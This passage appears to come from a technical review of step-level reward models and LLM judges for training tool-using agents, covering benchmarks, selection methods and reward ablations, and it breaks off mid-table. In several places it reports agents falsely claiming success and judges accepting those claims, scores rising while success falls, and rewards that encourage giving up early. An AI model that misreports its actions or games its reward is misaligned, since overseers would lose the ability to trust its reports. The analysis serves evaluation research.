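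More sampling reduces random error but can't correct a label that measures the wrong thing. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that a continuation may reach the correct answer by an invalid path. A bad step can get a good label if the model usually recovers from it. Labels can also be wrong in the other direction, when the model is too weak to make use of a good step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) found that, on reasoning tasks, Monte Carlo labels deviated significantly from human labels regardless of which model ran the continuations or how many it ran.

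That paper proposes letting the PRM revise its labels during training by combining each original label with its own confidence. This raised the average F1 score for recognizing correct steps, a measure that balances missed errors against false alarms, by up to 27 points over PRMs trained on the noisy labels. The gain suggests that a language model already contains some information about correct reasoning that the continuations didn't capture. But it probably couldn't apply a particular shop's requirement for photographs unless its input included the policy.

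*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes DuaShepherd, whose reward model has separate outputs for whether a step is correct and for the chance of success after it. This model does better than one with only the second output. For the refund task, the correctness output would still need labels from someone who knew the policy.

### Choosing among attempts

In a typical Best-of-N experiment, the agent makes N complete attempts at a task and the scorer picks one. In beam search, the agent proposes several next actions for each partial rollout at every turn, the scorer rates the results, and only the highest-scoring rollouts continue. Neither method changes the agent's weights.

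Xia and colleagues compared three scorers on nine agent tasks, including web shopping, household chores and games. The explicit scorer learned step values from the tree search. The implicit scorer learned from outcomes through the ratio of probabilities. The third was an eight-billion-parameter LLM judge that was prompted but not trained. The agent, LLaMA-3-8B, made five attempts per task. The baseline was greedy decoding, a single attempt in which the model always takes its most probable next token.

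| Scorer | Average of nine tasks | WebShop | ALFWorld (household tasks) | SciWorld (science experiments) | PDDL (planning games) | ToolQuery (looking up data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 52.7 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 48.5 | 37.7 | 76.1 |
| Explicit | 61.5 | 62.4 | 67.7 | 50.1 | 33.3 | 82.1 |
| Implicit | 54.7 | 60.5 | 61.8 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 81.2 |
| LLM judge | 52.1 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 29.3 | 22.9 | 83.1 |

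The explicit scorer did best overall, adding 8.8 points, and beam search brought the average to 63.3. But the judge beat the explicit scorer at looking up data, and all three scorers did worse than greedy decoding on the planning games. The explicit and implicit scorers had also trained on versions of three of the nine tasks.

A scorer can choose well among the five attempts and still end up below greedy decoding, because the attempts involve some randomness and may be worse on average than the greedy one. Oh and colleagues also report the average of the sampled attempts. On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, the small model Gemma4-4B succeeded in 48.5% of cases with greedy decoding and 38.8% on average when sampling. That average is missing for AgentRM's tasks, so it isn't clear whether the judge was worse than picking at random.

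AgentRM's explicit scorer also worked for an agent it hadn't trained on. With LLaMA-3-70B as the agent, Best-of-5 raised the average from 62.4 to 74.9, so the scorer had learned more than the smaller model's habits. It seems to have relied mostly on the actions. Retraining it without the agent's reasoning or the environment's replies lowered the average on the smaller model by only 3.2 points, to 58.3. The input to such a scorer could include an agent's request for a photograph, but not what the photograph showed.

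Xi and colleagues tested their PRM on WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft, in which an agent makes items from Minecraft recipes. They compared it with an outcome reward model and a "process value model", which is trained with a rollout's final reward as the label for every step. The results below are for a three-billion-parameter model. In each search, the scorer kept eight partial rollouts and scored eight next actions for each.

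| Method | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on expert rollouts, no search | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| Training on the agent's own successes, no search | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |
| Beam search, outcome reward model | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Beam search, process value model | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| Beam search, AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

The lead on WebShop is large, even allowing for the small test of 100 tasks. On the 90 BabyAI tasks, the lead over the process value model is less than one point. The comparison with methods that don't search is uneven, because beam search here evaluates up to 64 candidate actions per turn while greedy decoding produces one.

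AgentPRM also outperformed the same kind of PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels, scoring 76.0 against 70.5 on WebShop and 89.8 against 88.3 on BabyAI. But the Monte Carlo labels counted a step as good if just one of sixteen rollouts succeeded, so part of the gain may come from using a finer label. The paper's main claim is that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as its rivals. This refers to the number of attempts Best-of-N needs, not the compute used for labelling.

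Choudhury applied Best-of-N at every turn of ALFWorld. The agent wrote 16 candidate replies, the PRM scored them, and the agent carried out only the highest-scoring one. This suits tasks in which actions can't be undone, because the choice comes before the action. Both the agent and the PRM were versions of Llama 3.2 3B. Over three rounds, he trained each new agent against the latest PRM.

| Agent | Success without selection | Success with the PRM choosing from 16 |
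|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 64.9% | 67.9% |
| After round 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% |
| After round 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% |
| After round 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% |

The test set had 134 games, so selection gained 14 games after the first round and four in each of the other rows. A four-game gain is too small to be confident of the effect in any one row, though selection helped in every row. The same PRM selected actions in the first two rows, but the gain was much larger in the second. A scorer can only pick from the actions the agent proposes, and the trained agent apparently proposed better ones.

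With the same prompt, GPT-4o succeeded in 65.7% of the games and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 76.1%. Neither had been fine-tuned on the game, but the small model had, so the comparison shows the value of specialized training more than the quality of the PRM. It is unclear how many rollouts that training took. Choudhury's set-up specifies 10,000 per round, but a later comparison gives the same first-round result for 70,000. At about 15 actions per rollout, the lower figure means roughly 150,000 actions in the first round.

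To test the progress advantage, Oh and colleagues had two models attempt each task eight times in four benchmarks, including WebShop and the airline part of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench.

| Method | Gemma4-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight attempts | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| ThinkPRM-14B, a PRM trained on mathematics | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| Progress advantage | 38.8% | 62.1% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

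The progress advantage thus captured about half of the gain possible with a perfect scorer. These figures are somewhat optimistic, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge. The formula gives a number for every token, and these can be combined into one score per rollout in many ways, such as taking the average or the lowest value. They tried 25 combinations and reported the best for each model and benchmark. When they used one combination for all settings, the method still had the best average rank of the eight they compared, but by a smaller margin.

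They also trained their own version of the PRM by Xi and colleagues on 8,000 WebShop rollouts and let it choose from eight attempts by a third model. The attempts it chose succeeded in 33% of 100 tasks, compared with 35% for both the progress advantage and ThinkPRM-14B, and 31% for the average attempt. Differences of two tasks can't establish a ranking, but the PRM trained for WebShop did no better than two scorers that weren't.

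### What a successful choice leaves open

These experiments give fair evidence that learned scorers can rank attempts usefully, often well enough to justify making several, but much weaker evidence that the scores of intermediate steps are right.

The Best-of-N tests by Xi and colleagues use the score of the last step as the score for the whole rollout. The training label for that step is the outcome, so a model that predicts outcomes well will choose well even if all its earlier scores are wrong. Beam search uses the earlier scores, but only to rank the current candidates, so adding 0.3 to every score at the second turn would not change the search.

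A scorer may rank steps wrongly without lowering the success rate. Suppose a scorer for the refund task deducts 0.2 whenever the agent asks for a photograph, and otherwise gives correct Q-values. A beam search would drop the rollouts that verify the claim, but it would still choose the right order every time. Its success rate would be 100%, the same as with a scorer that favors asking for the photograph.

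Good selection also doesn't show that a scorer will work as a training reward. Best-of-N picks from what an unchanged agent produces, whereas training moves the agent towards whatever scores highest, including actions unlike any in the scorer's data. In one of Choudhury's training runs, success fell while the PRM's score kept rising. Some scorers do worse even without training when they have more candidates to choose from. With the smallest agent on WebShop, beam search guided by the outcome reward model fell from 19.5% to 8.0% as the search grew from two rollouts with two candidates each to eight rollouts with eight candidates each. AgentRM's implicit scorer also got worse on the planning games when it had many attempts to choose from.

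A more direct test compares the scores with where people say a rollout went wrong. Oh and colleagues used the Who&When benchmark, 184 failed rollouts in which annotators had marked the decisive error, and counted how often the lowest-scoring step was the one they marked. The trained PRMs did poorly. The progress advantage did better and, on one of the benchmark's two parts, came close to AgenTracer, a model trained to find such errors. But every rollout in the benchmark failed, so it contains no case like the service agent that refunds the right order without checking the claim.

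## LLM judges, tested against human labels

An LLM judge needs no step labels, unlike a trained step scorer. Researchers test its verdicts by having people label the same rollouts and counting how often the judge agrees with them. Some of these human-labeled collections include rollouts that succeeded despite a mistake, which Who&When does not.

### Verdicts on whole rollouts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 rollouts of agents that operate websites. The 351 tasks ranged from shopping and posting on a forum to updating schedules in office software. The agents ran on GPT-4o (November 2024 version), Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and recorded for each rollout whether the agent had achieved the goal, whether it had taken unnecessary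 actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated itself without making progress.

The twelve judges used the same four models and GPT-4o mini (July 2024). Most read the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last web page, as either a screenshot or a text outline. The main measure was precision, the share of rollouts a judge called successful that the experts also called successful. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge recognized. The table gives both for the judges that read the text outline and for the programs that normally check success on these tasks.

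| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the rollouts each one accepted had failed. The checking programs were stricter and rejected almost half of the successful rollouts. One, for example, required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

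A judge's precision depends partly on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge accepts 83% of successful rollouts and 15% of failed ones. Its precision is 70% if the agent succeeds 30% of the time, and 89% if the agent succeeds 60% of the time. When the judge supplies a reward, the gap between the two acceptance rates matters more than precision. Here the gap is 68 points, so if the judge's mistakes are random, they would shrink the difference in reward between two policies by about a third without reversing it.

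The judges' mistakes followed a pattern, however. Lù and colleagues found that judges readily accepted the agent's own account of events. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened a product in the first row but wrote that this was the right one, and the judge agreed. Another agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge accepted the claim. A service agent could mislead a judge in the same way by falsely writing "I have checked the photograph".

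Such mistakes can favour one agent over another. On WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of ordinary websites, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%. The GPT-4o judge put them at 50.0% and 52.6%, which reversed their ranking.

Judges did even worse at detecting side effects. The GPT-4o mini judge that read the text outline flagged 70.8% of the rollouts in which experts saw side effects, but only 7.2% of its flags were correct. The published rates are consistent with experts seeing side effects in 72 of the 1,106 test rollouts, or 6.5%, so a rollout flagged by this judge was barely more likely to have them than one picked at random.

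Newer judges can do much better, at least when a written policy defines the faults. Cao and colleagues confirmed nearly all the airline cases that GPT-5 (August 2025) flagged.

### A label for every step

In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label individual steps. They took 50 tasks from each of four benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles; GAIA, which involves research on the web; BFCL, which tests the use of tools over several turns; and τ²-Bench. Five models from 2025 (two sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5) attempted each task, producing 1,000 rollouts with 8,509 steps.

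A step gets +1 if it is correct and clearly advances the task, including by noticing and fixing an earlier mistake. It gets 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error. It gets −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because the agent misread a tool's output, invented evidence or broke a policy.

Under an error-propagation rule, all later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1, until the agent corrects it or moves on to an unaffected part of the task. This stops later steps from earning credit for careful work based on a false premise.

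In one of the published examples, which resembles rollout B of the refund task, an agent accepts a customer's claim without using the tool that could verify it.

Fan and colleagues gave the same labelling task to twenty judges, counting a model with written-out reasoning ("thinking") and the same model without it as separate judges. The models came out between July 2024 and January 2026. The researchers measured the share of step labels that matched the human labels, and counted the rollouts in which the judge correctly identified the first error or correctly marked none.

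| Judge | Released | Step labels matched | First error right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | December 2025 | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | January 2026 | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | December 2025 | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | December 2025 | 72.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | December 2025 | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | July 2025 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
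| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | September 2024 | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The benchmark's averages imply that roughly 63% of all steps have the label +1, so a judge that always answered +1 would match that share of the labels. Eight of the twenty judges did worse than this baseline. In BFCL the baseline is about 77%, and only three judges beat it, one of them by a single point.

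The judges also gave +1 to many neutral and wrong steps, and the smaller Qwen judge did so more than Gemini. GRPO would cancel a bias that raised every score equally, but a judge that misses a fault in one rollout and catches the same fault in another changes which rollout receives credit.

Neutral steps were the hardest for the judges to recognize. Fan and colleagues explain that the value of such a step often becomes clear only later, for instance when the agent does or doesn't use what a search returned. On the longest quarter of rollouts in each benchmark, the share of step labels that matched the human ones fell by 4 to 13 points, and accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 points.

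Judges can learn to match human labels to some extent. The researchers trained a model with GRPO on 800 of the rollouts, rewarding it for the share of its labels that matched the human ones. On the other 200, its accuracy rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Each task has five rollouts, so unless the split kept tasks apart, the model had already trained on many of the test tasks.

### Correct steps in failed rollouts

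The human labels also show how much a single score per rollout hides.

| Benchmark | Correct steps in failed rollouts | Wrong steps in successful rollouts | Average steps, failed | Average steps, successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 14.0% | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 12.4% | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.8% | 9.6 | 11.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 47.3% | 8.0% | 15.8 | 12.6 |

A failed BFCL rollout contains about six correct steps, and plain GRPO makes all of them less likely. Successful HotpotQA rollouts contain about two wrong steps for every five rollouts, and GRPO makes those more likely. Some of these errors cancel out over many rollouts, because a useful step appears more often in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

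Under the propagation rule, one early mistake can cause every later step to be labeled −1, so the 62.6% of steps labeled wrong in failed GAIA rollouts may not all be separate mistakes. In HotpotQA and GAIA, many first errors came at the first step, often a malformed tool call or a poor search plan. In τ²-Bench, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misread a new customer request.

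The rule also favours stopping early. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up on hard tasks before making more mistakes. Using the average step label as a reward would encourage this behaviour.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step verdicts help choose among eight attempts at a GAIA task. One method took the first attempt that the judge considered successful, and another took the attempt with the largest share of +1 steps. A combined method kept the attempts that the judge considered successful and then compared their steps.

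| Judge | By outcome | By share of +1 steps | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

The combined method beat the outcome verdict with every judge, most clearly with the two thinking models. Taking the most common answer among the eight attempts, without a judge, scored 49.1%. A perfect judge would have reached 77.4%.

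All the percentages are consistent with a test set of 53 tasks, so the gain from 56.6% to 64.2% is four tasks, and Gemini's gain is one. The outcome method is also a weak baseline because it picks the first attempt when the judge accepts several, so any sensible way to break ties might have helped. A judge that rated each finished attempt from 1 to 10 would be a fairer comparison.

An ablation removed the propagation rule, so that judges assessed every step independently. The combined method fell from 64.2% to 50.9% (seven tasks) with thinking DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge, and from 58.5% to 52.8% (three tasks) with Gemini. With DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking, it rose from 49.1% to 52.8% (two tasks). One plausible explanation for the two drops is that propagation makes the step labels resemble an outcome verdict, since a rollout that never recovers from an early error receives many −1s. A rule that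 helps to pick the successful attempt may therefore make the labels less useful for judging individual steps.

As in the earlier selection tests, the measure was the final answer, which doesn't register whether the chosen attempt skipped a required check.

### Finding errors in long logs

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a judge reads the log of a rollout and lists every error with its type and exact location. Four annotators marked 841 errors in 148 logs from agents that did web research or repaired software. Each log consists of spans, which record units of activity such as one call to a model or a tool. Errors occur in 575 of the 1,987 spans.

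Deshpande and colleagues tested eight models released between December 2024 and May 2025. A May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it correctly identified both the type and location of only 18.3% of errors in the research logs and 5.0% in the software logs, or about 11% on average. The research logs averaged about 287,000 tokens and the software logs about 617,000. Three of the eight models couldn't take in the software logs at all, and accuracy generally fell as logs got longer.

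About 42% of the labeled errors concern formatting or failure to follow an instruction, and annotators rated many of these as low impact. A judge could therefore miss many labeled errors and still find the ones that mattered. In the software logs, Gemini located few of the errors, but its overall scores for the rollouts correlated strongly with people's scores (0.82).

Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, got much better results by judging each span separately than by having the same model, GPT-5.4 (March 2026), judge the full log in a single pass. Their method also checks the whole run for problems such as repeated tool calls, and a language model then translates the findings into the benchmark's error types.

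| Measure | Research logs, one pass | Research logs, span by span | Software logs, one pass | Software logs, span by span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right location | 29.2% | 82.3% | 7.0% | 86.0% |
| Right location and type | 14.6% | 61.6% | 1.4% | 63.8% |
| F1 score for error types | 43.4% | 54.7% | 50.4% | 69.8% |

Newer models alone did not bring this improvement. In one pass, Claude Sonnet 4.6 located 33.6% of errors in the research logs and Gemini 3.1 Pro located 25.9% (both February 2026), compared with 54.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro a year earlier.

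The location figures show how many of a judge's reported errors point to a span with a marked error, so they don't penalize missed errors. The F1 score does, and the advantage is much smaller on that measure. The researchers work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Part of the gain may arise because a program that submits one span at a time can record which span each verdict concerns, so the judge doesn't have to name it. Across the whole collection, 29% of spans contain an error, so a judge that named spans at random would be right about 29% of the time. In one pass, GPT-5.4 did no better than this on the research logs and far worse on the software logs, although it recognized the types of error reasonably well. It may have noticed many errors but attached the wrong identifiers to them.

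Separate verdicts can miss problems, as Madvil and colleagues illustrate with an agent that searched for two airflow figures and finally invented them. The span checks caught a malformed tool call and the invented figures, but not the irrelevant search results or the repeated failed calls, which were visible only in the run as a whole. Likewise, a judge that saw only the refund step of the kettle task would not know whether the agent had asked for a photograph earlier.

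### The decisive error

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of failed rollouts from teams of agents. A judge must name the agent responsible and the decisive step. *RAFFLES* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2025) defines that step as the earliest serious fault whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

Under this definition, a perfect judge would ignore some faults. In rollout D, the agent doesn't request the photograph and then refunds the wrong order. Only the wrong refund counts, because the rollout would have succeeded if the agent had refunded the right order, but not if it had only requested the photograph.

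RAFFLES implements the definition as a procedure. A judge proposes a step as the critical fault and gives reasons. Three further prompts then check whether the step was a fault, whether it was the first critical one, and whether correcting it would have changed the outcome. Each returns a confidence from 0 to 100, and a simple program checks the proposal against the log. If the total confidence is too low, the judge reads the objections and tries again.

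The benchmark has 126 shorter logs of about 9 steps each and 58 longer logs of about 51 steps each. The table gives the share of logs in which each method found the exact step, with at most two retries for RAFFLES.

| Judge model | Logs | One pass | Step by step | RAFFLES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | shorter | 19.0% | 6.3% | 43.7% |
| | longer | 6.9% | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | shorter | 14.3% | 19.8% | 44.4% |
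| | longer | 3.4% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | shorter | 29.4% | 30.2% | 51.6% |
| | longer | 3.4% | 12.1% | 22.4% |

RAFFLES clearly beats a single pass, but even its best result on the longer logs, with up to five retries, is 16 of 58 (27.6%). The same procedure, without the check on whether a fault was decisive, found 84.9% of first errors in one set of mathematical solutions. The standard for a wrong step is clearer in mathematics, and the solutions are much shorter than the agent logs.

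Many wrong answers were close. On the shorter logs, Llama's single pass found the exact step 19% of the time and came within one step of it 49% of the time. Random guesses in a nine-step log would come within one step about 31% of the time. A neighbouring step may be good enough for a person looking for a bug, but a step reward based on it would go to the wrong action.

FAMAS instead compares repeated runs of the same task. With Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024), it found the decisive step in 41.4% of the longer logs, more than RAFFLES did, but in only 23.8% of the shorter ones. Repeated runs give direct evidence about which actions are associated with failure, but developers must be able to restart the environment.

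Cost and speed also matter if a judge scores training rollouts. With Claude Sonnet 4, RAFFLES took about 16 seconds and cost about 12 cents to judge a nine-step log. At that price, judging a GRPO group of 64 rollouts would cost about $7.60 per task, excluding the rollouts themselves.

An LLM judge's verdicts can be useful in total even when individual verdicts are poor. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* added up the blame over all the longer logs, and under each of its three methods, the agent blamed most often was also the one people blamed most often. A developer could use such totals to decide which part of a system to repair. GRPO also averages over many rollouts, but the judge's errors cancel there only if they aren't consistently biased towards certain actions.

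### Judging without hindsight

A judge that guides an agent while it works can see only the steps so far. In training, developers usually compute rewards after the rollout ends, so a judge can read all of it. Most of these tests measure judges that see the whole rollout. In *AgentProcessBench*, the judge receives the complete rollout and an instruction to assess each step by what the agent could have known at the time.

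The step-by-step method in the table above does hide later steps from the judge. It goes through the log in order and stops at the first step the judge considers an error. Zhu and colleagues conclude that partial logs aren't enough for robust results, and Llama's results support this. But gpt-oss-20b and Claude Sonnet 4 both did better step by step than in a single pass over the full log, especially on longer logs. These two models may have gained more from focusing on one step at a time than they lost by not seeing what came next.

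This is a limited test of judging without hindsight. One false alarm early in a log ends the search, so a judge that would classify most steps correctly might still score badly. The judge must also find the mistake that the agent never repairs, which nobody can identify for certain from the early steps alone. A better test would give annotators and judges the same partial record and compare their verdicts on the next action.

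Seeing what happened after a step can help an LLM judge grade it, but can also mislead the judge. Suppose the service agent searches the customer's orders by date and finds nothing because the customer gave the wrong month. The search was sensible at the time, but a judge that sees the empty result may mark it as neutral or wrong. Training on that verdict would discourage a good first attempt.

### Where annotators disagree

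Two people labelled each rollout in *AgentProcessBench* independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps before they discussed the rest. Some agreement would occur by chance because most steps have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.767 implies a p_e of about 0.53. The annotators' agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect, which is good for work of this kind, but they initially disagreed on more than 900 steps.

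Fan and colleagues showed the human labellers official solutions and the labels proposed by DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). People who see the same suggestions may agree more because of them, so as a check, a separate group labelled 100 of the rollouts without any model's suggestions. Their labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps.

The researchers take this as a sign that the suggestions made the work easier more than they biased it, but the five-point difference fits either explanation. A strong bias is less likely because the final labels agreed with the three models' labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, and because Gemini, the judge that matched people best, was not among the models whose suggestions the labelers saw.

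The best judge matched 81.6% of the labels, about two and a half points less than the 84% for people who worked without suggestions. With 100 rollouts, that difference is too small to establish that people were better. Much of the strongest judge's remaining disagreement may therefore be due to the labels, but Llama 3.3 70B, at 54.4%, is a weak judge.

No such comparison exists for identifying the first error, where the best judge scored 65.8%. One disputed step can decide the result for a whole rollout. If one annotator sees a mistake at step three of ten and another considers it harmless, the propagation rule may make their labels differ on all eight steps from there on, and they also name different first errors. The 8,509 labels are therefore far from independent.

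For the web agents in *AgentRewardBench*, weak judges explain more of the gap between judges and human labels. A second expert checked GPT-4o's WebArena rollouts and agreed with the first on 89.3% of verdicts. If the disagreements were split evenly in both directions, one expert's precision against the other would be about 87%. The GPT-4o judge's precision on WebArena was 70.2%.

Some disagreements come from conventions that annotators could have set differently. *AgentProcessBench* instructs judges to give +1 to an opening greeting and to an action that the user explicitly asked for, even if the action departs from the overall goal. A shop might want its agent to question such a request. A judge that followed other conventions would be less accurate on the benchmark without being worse at assessing the agent.

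*TRAIL* has similar problems, according to Madvil and colleagues. In one log, an agent repeatedly called a scrolling tool with invalid arguments. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span at two steps and to the model's span at the next two, although the cause was the same. They also labelled a single failure to use a search tool as both "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance". A judge that applied a consistent rule would still lose points against such labels.

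The record of an agent's run sometimes doesn't show whether a step was correct. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a broken dependency or a malformed task can make a correct action look faulty. It recommends rerunning the task with one part of the set-up changed, and leaving the cause unresolved if the evidence fits several explanations. The labels +1, 0 and −1 have no separate value for unresolved cases. A 0 may mean that a step achieved little or that nobody could tell whether it helped, and a reward built from these labels would treat the two alike.

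Neither good selection nor agreement with people shows how a judge will perform as a training reward. Suppose a service agent falsely claims to have checked the photograph in 4% of its rollouts, and the judge accepts every such claim but makes no other mistakes. The judge then agrees with people 96% of the time. If training on its verdicts raises the share of rollouts with false claims to 50%, the same judge will agree with people only 50% of the time.

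## Training experiments that change only the reward

Training the same model on the same tasks with different rewards shows directly how the reward affects what the model learns. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards for a trip-planning agent, each given once, at the end of the rollout. Other experiments add a reward at every step, or keep the outcome reward and change how training divides the credit for it.

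### Four rewards for travel plans

Wu and colleagues used the TravelPlanner test, where a typical hard request is for a seven-day trip for two through three cities in Texas, on a budget of $5,000, without flights and in rooms that allow smoking. The agent searches a local database with six tools and writes an itinerary. A program then checks the itinerary against eight commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and up to five kinds of constraint from the request, such as the budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

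The SUCCESS reward is 1 for such a plan and 0 for any other. MACRO adds a point for passing all the commonsense rules and another for meeting all the constraints. SUM also adds the share of the rules and the share of the constraints that the plan satisfies. CURRICULUM starts with SUM and moves to SUCCESS during training.

Suppose two plans pass every commonsense rule, but one meets three of four constraints and the other meets two. SUM scores them 2.75 and 2.5, so GRPO can reinforce the first plan more strongly. MACRO gives both plans 1, and SUCCESS gives both 0. Wu and colleagues call SUM dense, but it gives credit for each criterion rather than each step, so it doesn't show which step caused a failed check.

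The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each was first trained on 1,198 successful rollouts from a stronger model, with an average of 9.2 tool calls per rollout. Reinforcement learning then used GRPO on about 1,000 new requests, with eight rollouts per request. The table gives success rates on 1,000 test tasks.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
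|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6.9% | 33.1% | 30.1% | 33.8% | 34.9% |
| 3B | 12.2% | 47.0% | 48.2% | 46.6% | 49.9% |
| 7B | 19.7% | 62.8% | 58.9% | 60.9% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need the staged reward, that the largest model does best with SUM, and that outcome-only feedback is insufficient because SUCCESS never came first. The figures support this only weakly. SUCCESS came second at both 1.5B and 7B, 1.1 and 1.9 points behind the best reward, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance on 1,000 tasks.

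Training runs also vary by chance, and the results include only one figure for each model and reward, with no repeated runs or error bars. The larger gaps, such as the 5.8 points between SUM and CURRICULUM at 7B, are less likely to be noise from the test set, but a second training run could still change them. Each of the four rewards produced most of the improvement, and at 7B even the worst raised success by 37 points.

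Other training choices mattered more than the reward. With the 3B model and the CURRICULUM reward, training on hard requests alone gave a success rate of 25.9%, compared with 49.9% for a mix of easy, medium and hard ones. At that size, the success rates for the best and worst rewards were only 3.3 points apart.

SUM had a clearer effect on plans that failed. At 7B, 87.4% of plans satisfied all the commonsense rules after training with SUM, compared with 78.3% after training with SUCCESS. SUM also scored higher at the two smaller sizes. The models apparently learned from partial credit to satisfy more of the checks, even when it did little to raise the share of plans that satisfied all of them.

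### What the travel agents lost elsewhere

Wu and colleagues also tested the trained agents on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. None of the agents had trained on this kind of task.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS | CURRICULUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 11.5% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 21.8% | 16.9% |
| 3B | 30.7% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 31.6% | 35.0% |
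| 7B | 41.9% | 36.7% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 41.1% |

At 7B, the reward that did best on travel plans lowered average accuracy on these questions by about five points, while MACRO raised it by one. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to overly dense rewards, which they think made the model overfit to the travel task's format. But reward density alone doesn't explain the pattern, because SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 3.2 points, and SUM did better than SUCCESS at 1.5B.

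Nearly half of the five-point loss comes from one of the seven sets, Bamboogle, where accuracy fell from 53.6% to 37.6%. Accuracy also fell on the other six, by between 1 and 6 points. This is a good reason to test agents outside the training task, though showing which reward causes the loss would take repeated runs.

### A step scorer trained alongside the agent

A reward that is dense in time requires a way to score each step. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents iStar, which learns to score steps during training. After each batch of rollouts, iStar trains a second language model on pairs of rollouts of the same task, one better and one worse. It then computes an implicit reward for each step from the probabilities that the second model and the agent assign to the action. AgentRM used the same kind of reward for selection,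 but unlike AgentRM, iStar updates the second model as the agent changes.

iStar normalizes the step rewards across all the steps in a group and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole rollout:

$$A_{i,t}=A^{E}_i+\alpha A^{S}_{i,t}$$

Here Aᴱ compares the outcomes of rollouts, Aˢ compares steps, and α is the weight on the step scores (Liu and colleagues set it to 1). A useful step in a failed rollout can therefore lose less credit than the mistakes around it.

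The experiments used 7B models on WebShop, the simulated online shop, and on VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle shown as images. PPO uses a critic. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. GiGPO computes step advantages from outcomes alone by comparing the results of different actions that rollouts took from the same state. Each figure in the table is the average of three training runs, followed by the reported spread.

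| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
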